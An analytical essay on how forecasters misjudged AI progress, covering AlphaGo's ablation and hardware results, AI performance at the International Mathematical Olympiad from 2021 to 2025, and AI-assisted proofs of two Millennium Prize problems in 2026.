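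Two games on very different machines are a weak basis for a trend. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted in 2014 that progress had recently slowed, so a careful forecaster might have predicted slower progress. Still, Coulom's ten-year estimate was far from what a simple extrapolation would have given.

### Searching by playing games to the end

A chess program searches a branching tree of possible moves and scores the positions where the search stops, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces. This method works badly in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 80. That gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with 10¹²³ in chess. Positions are also much harder to score, because the worth of each stone depends on the stones around it.

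Around 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of games to the end with random moves for both sides, and counts the wins instead of scoring positions. If move A leads to a win in 73% of these games and move B in 54%, A is probably better. The program then spends more of its games on the promising branches, so it looks furthest ahead there.

Schaeffer and colleagues thought it best not to score positions at all and planned to improve the random moves with a little knowledge of Go. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had proposed brute-force calculation, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. DeepMind instead trained neural networks to choose promising moves and score positions.

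### The two networks

The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet Go server. It learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other groups. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions and adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. This improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

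The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on human games, it memorised the games, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games, finished each with the improved policy network, and trained the value network on a single position from each. A single estimate from this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

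AlphaGo joins the networks with tree search by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree. At each point it picks the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the move's average result so far and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
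2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it may add the new position, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves that follow.
3. It scores the new position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, *v*, and a much faster and cruder move-picker plays one game to the end, a *rollout*, with result *z*. The score is 0.5*v* + 0.5*z*.
4. It updates the averages for every move on the path.

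The bonus makes the search try likely moves first without ignoring the others. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.04, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets one proportional to 0.1. In step 3, results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, the position scores 0.6. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

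Stronger components did not always make AlphaGo stronger. The policy network improved through self-play was the better player, but AlphaGo did better with the original network trained on human games, perhaps because people consider a wider range of good moves. DeepMind also tested a larger policy network that averaged its answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board. This network won 69% of direct games against the standard one, but the version of AlphaGo that used it won only 5% of its games, because the network took 55 milliseconds per position instead of about 5, which left time for far fewer positions.

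### Removing the parts

Silver and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system and measuring how much worse it became. They rated each version on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 230 points gives the higher-rated player a 79% chance of winning and equals roughly one amateur grade. Every version ran on one machine with five seconds per move.

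| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Pair | Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Pair | Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| Pair | No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| Single part | No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Single part (no search) | Yes | No | No | 1517 |
| Single part | No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the best existing program, rated 1929 in the same tournament. Each part alone was weaker than Crazy Stone, every pair of parts was stronger, and the full system was 961 points ahead. At the earlier pace of 0.9 grades a year, that lead equals between four and five years of progress.

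AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without rollouts, but that version still used tree search. The policy network playing with no search won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Brundage wrote incorrectly that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search.

The Elo gains from the parts were fairly close to additive. Rollouts alone had a rating of 1457. Adding the policy network raised it by 959 points, and adding the value network instead raised it by 620. The sum of 1457 and both gains is 3036, a little above the full system's actual rating of 2890. The same calculation starting from the value network alone gives 2599, which is below it. A forecaster who knew how the single parts and the pairs performed could therefore have predicted the full system's rating to within about 300 points, but one who knew only the single parts would have seen none as strong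 as Crazy Stone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo broke the trend with little new technique, so a program with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may be nowhere near 95% as capable as one with all 20. The ablation also shows that a few additions can make a large difference, but it doesn't show strength staying flat until the last part was added. Going from one part to two gained between 422 and 959 points, and adding the third gained between 474 and 813.

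### Hardware and Google's money

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which suit the calculations in neural networks. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no graphics chips. Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's rating changed with its hardware, at two seconds per move:

| Ordinary processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
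|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only about one grade better than Crazy Stone. Brundage concluded from figures like this one that the gain on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the headline suggested.

But the hardware helped only because the networks could use it. The version with rollouts alone had the same machine available but didn't use its graphics chips, and it rated 1457. Something similar had happened earlier in Go, over a longer period. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, and began to help again once programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of Go and four other fields, attributes half or more of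 all improvement to computing power. That share includes the algorithm changes that made the extra power usable, so the study can't separate the two explanations either.

Chess programmers could buy the same processors as Go programmers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Cheaper computing alone did not produce a jump in chess when Go had one.

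Google's resources also mattered. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. Training AlphaGo's first policy network alone took 50 graphics chips about three weeks. About a year before AlphaGo's win became public, game AI experts at a gathering had agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress in computer Go. But small teams were also improving quickly once they added neural networks. Facebook's program rose two to three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, one of the best commercial programs, briefly reached a higher rank than the standard version ever had. Others were already building similar programs, and Google probably brought the result forward by a few years.

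### How clear a combination miss it was

Coulom's forecast meets two of the four tests for a combination miss, since he gave a date and the outcome was far from it. The requirement that he had judged the parts about right is a problem, because when he spoke to *Wired* nobody had shown that a neural network could play Go well. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained one that, without any search, beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games, according to Chess Programming Wiki. GNU Go was weak, but the same month an article in *MIT Technology Review* said that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. Bowling gave his five-year limit in 2015, after these results, but Brundage does not report his reasons.

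So Coulom mainly failed to foresee a new technique, and the people known to have made forecasts after it appeared did not make his mistake. The combined effect of the techniques explains the gap fairly well. Combining them on one machine put AlphaGo 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, and running it on many machines added another 250. AlphaGo is therefore strong evidence that combining techniques can produce a large gain, but only weak evidence that forecasters who know the techniques overlook such gains.

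### What the successors left out

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only from games against itself. It used one network instead of two, and no rollouts. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Brundage had wondered in 2016 how much AlphaGo owed to its collection of human games, and AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without them.

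In the 2016 ablation, removing the rollouts lowered the program's rating by 713 points, yet a year and a half later a program without them was the strongest in the world. An ablation measures what a part adds to one system, and that amount can shrink to nothing as the other parts improve. Training runs had also become far larger by the time the simpler design appeared. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the computation used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero.

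DeepMind also paired tree search with neural networks in AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and later in AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements.

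## Olympiad mathematics, 2021 to 2025

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write full proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each proof earns up to seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In July 2024 AlphaProof and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In July 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the minimum for gold. The best-known forecasts from 2022 had put the chance of an AI winning gold by then at between 2% and 16%.

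### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

The first scored forecasts were about easier mathematics. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, paid 60 to 70 people on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Someone had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These were the results after the first year:

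| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH to reach 52% in June 2025, so models made nearly four years of predicted progress in one year. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the forecasters look overconfident. But Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, which faced no such limit, and the actual result of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast even for 2026. He then registered his own forecasts for mid-2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the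 66th, so one year of surprises had been enough to correct his forecasts.

A reader of the 2022 results suggested that the jump on MATH was partly due to how earlier models were tested. The only scores available in 2021 came from two older models that used neither chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, nor self-consistency, in which it answers many times and the most common answer counts. Forecasters who extrapolated from those scores would have missed the gains from better elicitation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the MMLU result was also outside the forecasters' 90% range.

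In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a question on which they disagreed and settled on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano put bronze or silver at about 20% and solving the hardest problem at 4%. He called his forecast an intuition about a field that he had never worked in and that had almost no trend to extrapolate.

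Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money and measured it in bits. A forecaster earns one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other gave it. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits. Christiano conceded after the 2025 contest, though he had written earlier that neither of them had thought about the question carefully enough for the result to count for much.

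Later in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the question to 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by July 2025, and domain experts estimated 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a harder contest in Romania, explained how a program could win gold without solving the hardest problems. It could turn geometry problems into polynomial equations and solve them by calculation, earning 14 points in a year with two geometry problems. It would then need an easy combinatorics problem and a suitable one in algebra or number theory. The commenter thought a dedicated program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper. DeepMind's 2024 approach was quite similar and used a separate program for geometry.

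### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry proofs need a point that is not in the original figure. For example, to show that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. Once the right point is added, the rest of the proof follows mechanically, but there are infinitely many points to choose from.

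*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it proves the theorem or can't derive any new facts. If it gets stuck, the language model proposes one new point, and the engine tries again.

To train the language model without any human proofs, the team generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and let the engine deduce what it could from each. They then traced each conclusion back to the conditions it needed, which gave them 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used a point that the theorem did not mention, and these examples taught the model when to add points.

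The team tested several versions on 30 past Olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems. Adding GPT-4, an ordinary language model, raised the total to 15, while adding a model trained for the job raised it to 25. An average gold medallist would solve about 26. Someone who knew how GPT-4 and the engine performed, both separately and together, would still have expected far fewer than 25.

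Later work has made the language model look less important. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that a purely symbolic system built around Wu's method solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solves 25 of the 30, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that a better rule for choosing them solves 28. Hand-written rules solved only 18 in the earlier test, and random points should not beat them, so the later system probably had a better engine or searched more. Still, simpler combinations that nobody had tried properly could match AlphaGeometry's score.

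*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original system. The new version used a model based on Google's Gemini, ten times as much training data and an engine about a hundred times faster. It also extended the language for stating problems, which had covered 66% of the problems and now covered 88%. The original system solved 82% of the problems it could express. At that rate, the wider language alone would have raised its score to 72%, which accounts for a bit more than half of the improvement.

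### AlphaProof

AlphaProof handles the other subjects. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat theorem proving as something like a board game. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search through the possible moves.

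AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into several parts that must all be proved, only the longest part counts. If the parts need three and seven tactics, the position scores −7, not −10. An even split into five and five would score −5, which encourages AlphaProof to divide hard goals into parts of similar difficulty.

A theorem prover needs many different problems to train on, unlike a chess or Go program, which always starts from the same position. People have written few problems in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million from ordinary mathematical language, producing about 80 million Lean versions. Even mistranslations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

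Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The reinforcement learning used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's specialised chips for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates many variations of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them before returning to the original. The table shows how often AlphaProof solved past non-geometry Olympiad problems with different amounts of computing.

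| Average computing per problem | Training during the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | No | 33.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | No | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days | Yes | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days | Yes | 58.3% |

AlphaProof's success rate rose by 25 percentage points with 360,000 times as much compute. Even with training during the test, it solved only 20% of combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

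### One point short in 2024

Experts translated the 2024 problems into Lean and AlphaGeometry's language by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of possible answers to each, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold threshold of 29 points.

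This result did combine techniques. AlphaProof contributed 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 contributed 7, and both depended on language models, search and automatic checking. But the result was also close to what people had described in 2022, including the weakness in combinatorics, and the systems took far more time than the contest allows.

AlphaProof also solved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. This did not count as the event to which Christiano had given 4%. He had anticipated that some hard-looking algebra would be easy for machines, so his rule treated Problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, an essay published shortly before the 2025 contest, describes AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 as a long, tedious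 analysis of cases that no human would want to read.

### General models in 2025

The 2025 results came from a different kind of system. On 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. It read the official statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under the same time limits as the students and without tools or internet access. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes Wei as saying the team had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered this the most impressive part of the result.

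Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the Olympiad's coordinators had graded its proofs. Its system was a version of Gemini called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. The team also used new reinforcement learning methods and more data on proofs, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The model was therefore less specialised than AlphaProof, but the team still prepared it for the contest. Luong called the change from special-purpose tools to a general model a "big paradigm shift" in *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems*.

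The 2025 gold medal makes the mathematical advance look larger than it was. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale he calls MOHS. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses his ratings to compare 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and missed one rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. With a more typical set, the same models might well have missed gold.

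The clearer improvement was in reliability. Each model had one chance to submit, and its five proofs had no gaps. No computer could check these proofs step by step, so the models had to avoid mistakes or find them on their own.

### What the forecasters failed to foresee

For the 2022 tournament, general progress is the better explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the probabilities that participants had given to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks:

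| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress on reading and general knowledge as well as mathematics, so they misjudged the component skills. Both groups gave Olympiad gold the lowest probability, but it was also the hardest of the four forecast targets, and anyone pessimistic about the benchmarks would be more pessimistic about it.

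Christiano wrote that a win would suggest that AI progress depends on engineering effort "rather than a slow march of smooth ML scaling". That explanation fits DeepMind's 2024 systems, which were major engineering projects with parts built for mathematics, but it fits the 2025 models much less well, because they came from scaling up training methods that companies were already using for general reasoning. In 2022, people debating the bet mostly discussed formal provers and special-purpose solvers, and hardly considered that a general language model might succeed first.

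Even specialists were slow to expect language models to succeed at the Olympiad. Hubert and colleagues' AlphaProof paper, published in November 2025, describes it as still out of reach for current language models, though they must have written that before the July 2025 results.

Epoch AI's essay from just before the contest gives the most detailed test. It put the chance of AlphaProof winning gold at 70%, if DeepMind released a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Its main reason was that reinforcement learning relied on problems with short answers that a computer could check, while the Olympiad required proofs. The best public models had solved only two of the six problems on the similar US contest that spring.

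Language models did solve Problem 3, though it was unusually easy that year. The forecaster identified the right obstacle but expected models to take longer to overcome it. This is closer to a combination miss than anything in the 2022 forecasts, since the surprise was how well training on short answers carried over to proofs. Neither company published experiments that removed one ingredient at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from extra training on proofs. AlphaProof may have helped too, since Epoch AI thought it plausible that some of Deep Think's training data came from it.

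Some forecasters were not surprised by the 2025 gold medals. By early 2025, the 284 people answering Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median date of April 2026. In December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. Only 15 people had answered that second question, but they gave a general-purpose language model a substantial chance of winning gold. Both questions set a stricter condition than the 2025 results met, because the winning models were neither open-source nor public. Meanwhile, the price on a prediction market about Christiano and Yudkowsky's question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, fell from about 85% to a little over 40% shortly before the 2025 results.

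Other systems did equally well on the same problems. Epoch AI reports that the company Harmonic solved the same five with a model that writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof does. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, got a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding a scaffold, without further training. Because such different designs reached the same score, an easy set of problems and improved language models probably explain the timing better than any one combination of techniques.

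## The Millennium Prize problems, 2025 to 2026

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades when the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for each in 2000. They are much harder than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Six of the seven were still open at the start of September 2026. By the end of November, mathematicians using AI had settled two of them, one about the flow of fluids and the other about prime numbers. Nearly all forecasters had expected this to take years or decades.

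### Forecasts before September 2026

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that was published in 2026. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and put the chance at 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

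The last column of the table converts each forecast into a chance per year, on the assumption that the chance never changes.

| Made in | Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Even chance by about 2054 | 2% |
| 2025 | Expert panel | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
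| 2025 | Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% | 10% |

The wording of the first two questions makes those misses larger. The survey named a Millennium problem only as an example, so other famous conjectures would count too, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The panel's question also allowed for substantial help from AI, so a proof by a mathematician working with AI would count. Alexander paraphrases the summer question, whose exact terms could matter. If it required official acceptance of the proof, some of the forecasters' doubt may have been about the time needed for formal validation, which could take several years.

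Forecasters raised their estimates, but not nearly enough. If the chance of such a proof were a steady 10% a year, the chance of two within a given eleven weeks would be about 1 in 4,000. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### An unfashionable way to break the equations

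The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and *f* any outside force. The left side is acceleration and the right side is the sum of the forces. The Millennium problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. The Clay Institute's official text has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that smoothness can break down. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, a simpler case that researchers often study alongside the full problem.

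Most experts left out the external force *f* because they assumed it did not affect whether a blowup could happen. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder and found a likely blowup in the Euler equations. A later proof confirmed the blowup by accounting for every possible numerical error. Similar computer-assisted methods came to dominate the field.

Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, and Diego Córdoba, who supervised it, took a different route. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method:

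1. They build an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations, with its own smooth outside force.
2. They combine the layers into an "infinite cascade", which does have a singularity.
3. The combined force may no longer be smooth, in the same way that infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a zigzag with sharp corners.

By 2023 they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a force that was not smooth. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so they still needed a cascade whose total force stayed smooth. About a year before the proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. They used language models to work through the possibilities. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that progress was slow until 15 August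 2026, when they showed that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the work went:

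1. The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could message others in their group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth, and others tried to make it blow up.
2. They also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force at all.
3. This persuaded the researchers that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
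4. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help. The researchers also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run.

The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. It describes a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth. This proves versions C and D, which settles the problem.

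The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier-Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have written about 13 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, and sent 270 messages. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier-Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, which fits the company's own estimate of several million.

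OpenAI's mathematicians were in effect part of the scaffold, because they chose the targets, noticed which result to build on and moved ideas between groups, though they did not write the proof.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster released a statement about his and Alpöge's results the night before OpenAI's announcement. He alleged that word of their method had reached OpenAI, and that its researchers had then used a model to finish the work with a single prompt. He also seemed to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done using its products. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated the main issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

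OpenAI denied seeing any of the pair's work before they published it. It acknowledged the rumour and said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also recognised that the pair were the first to prove blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. However, its Navier-Stokes proof followed a similar method.

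That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The rumour may have mattered even if OpenAI's account is complete, because it prompted the company to try these problems that week. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

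### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies that the formula's error is never larger than roughly √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

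In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Claude, its AI model, on a question about primes related to the Riemann hypothesis. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Even after the Navier-Stokes proof, experts and forecasters expected a long wait. In October Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The Metaculus forecast was a date in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the Riemann proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier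 than 2035. When asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude gave a probability of 0.05%.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the function Riemann studied. In the accompanying letter, Alpöge describes starting from a toy version of the problem that combined "two quite different ideas", one of them new. Alpöge then found a realistic setting that resembled the toy one, and Claude did much of the work from there.

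The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of points in a set by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. For a given degree, the bound is tighter when each zero repeats more times. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point in the set, the set has at most 100 points.

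Finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the usual sense, so they have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift serves as one more repetition. Claude proposed using √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

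### How far apart the ideas were

In March 2026 Tao thought that solving such a problem would probably depend on mathematics that did not yet exist, or on linking areas that nobody had linked before. So far mathematicians have found no new type of mathematics in the proof. It does make new connections, using ideas from Fourier analysis, the study of functions as sums of waves, to join Stepanov's argument to theta lifts. However, number theorists already used all of these. Stepanov's theorem was a famous model for the Riemann Hypothesis, so the idea of carrying it over to whole numbers was old. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That makes the proof a very wide combination of ideas, mostly from one branch of mathematics.

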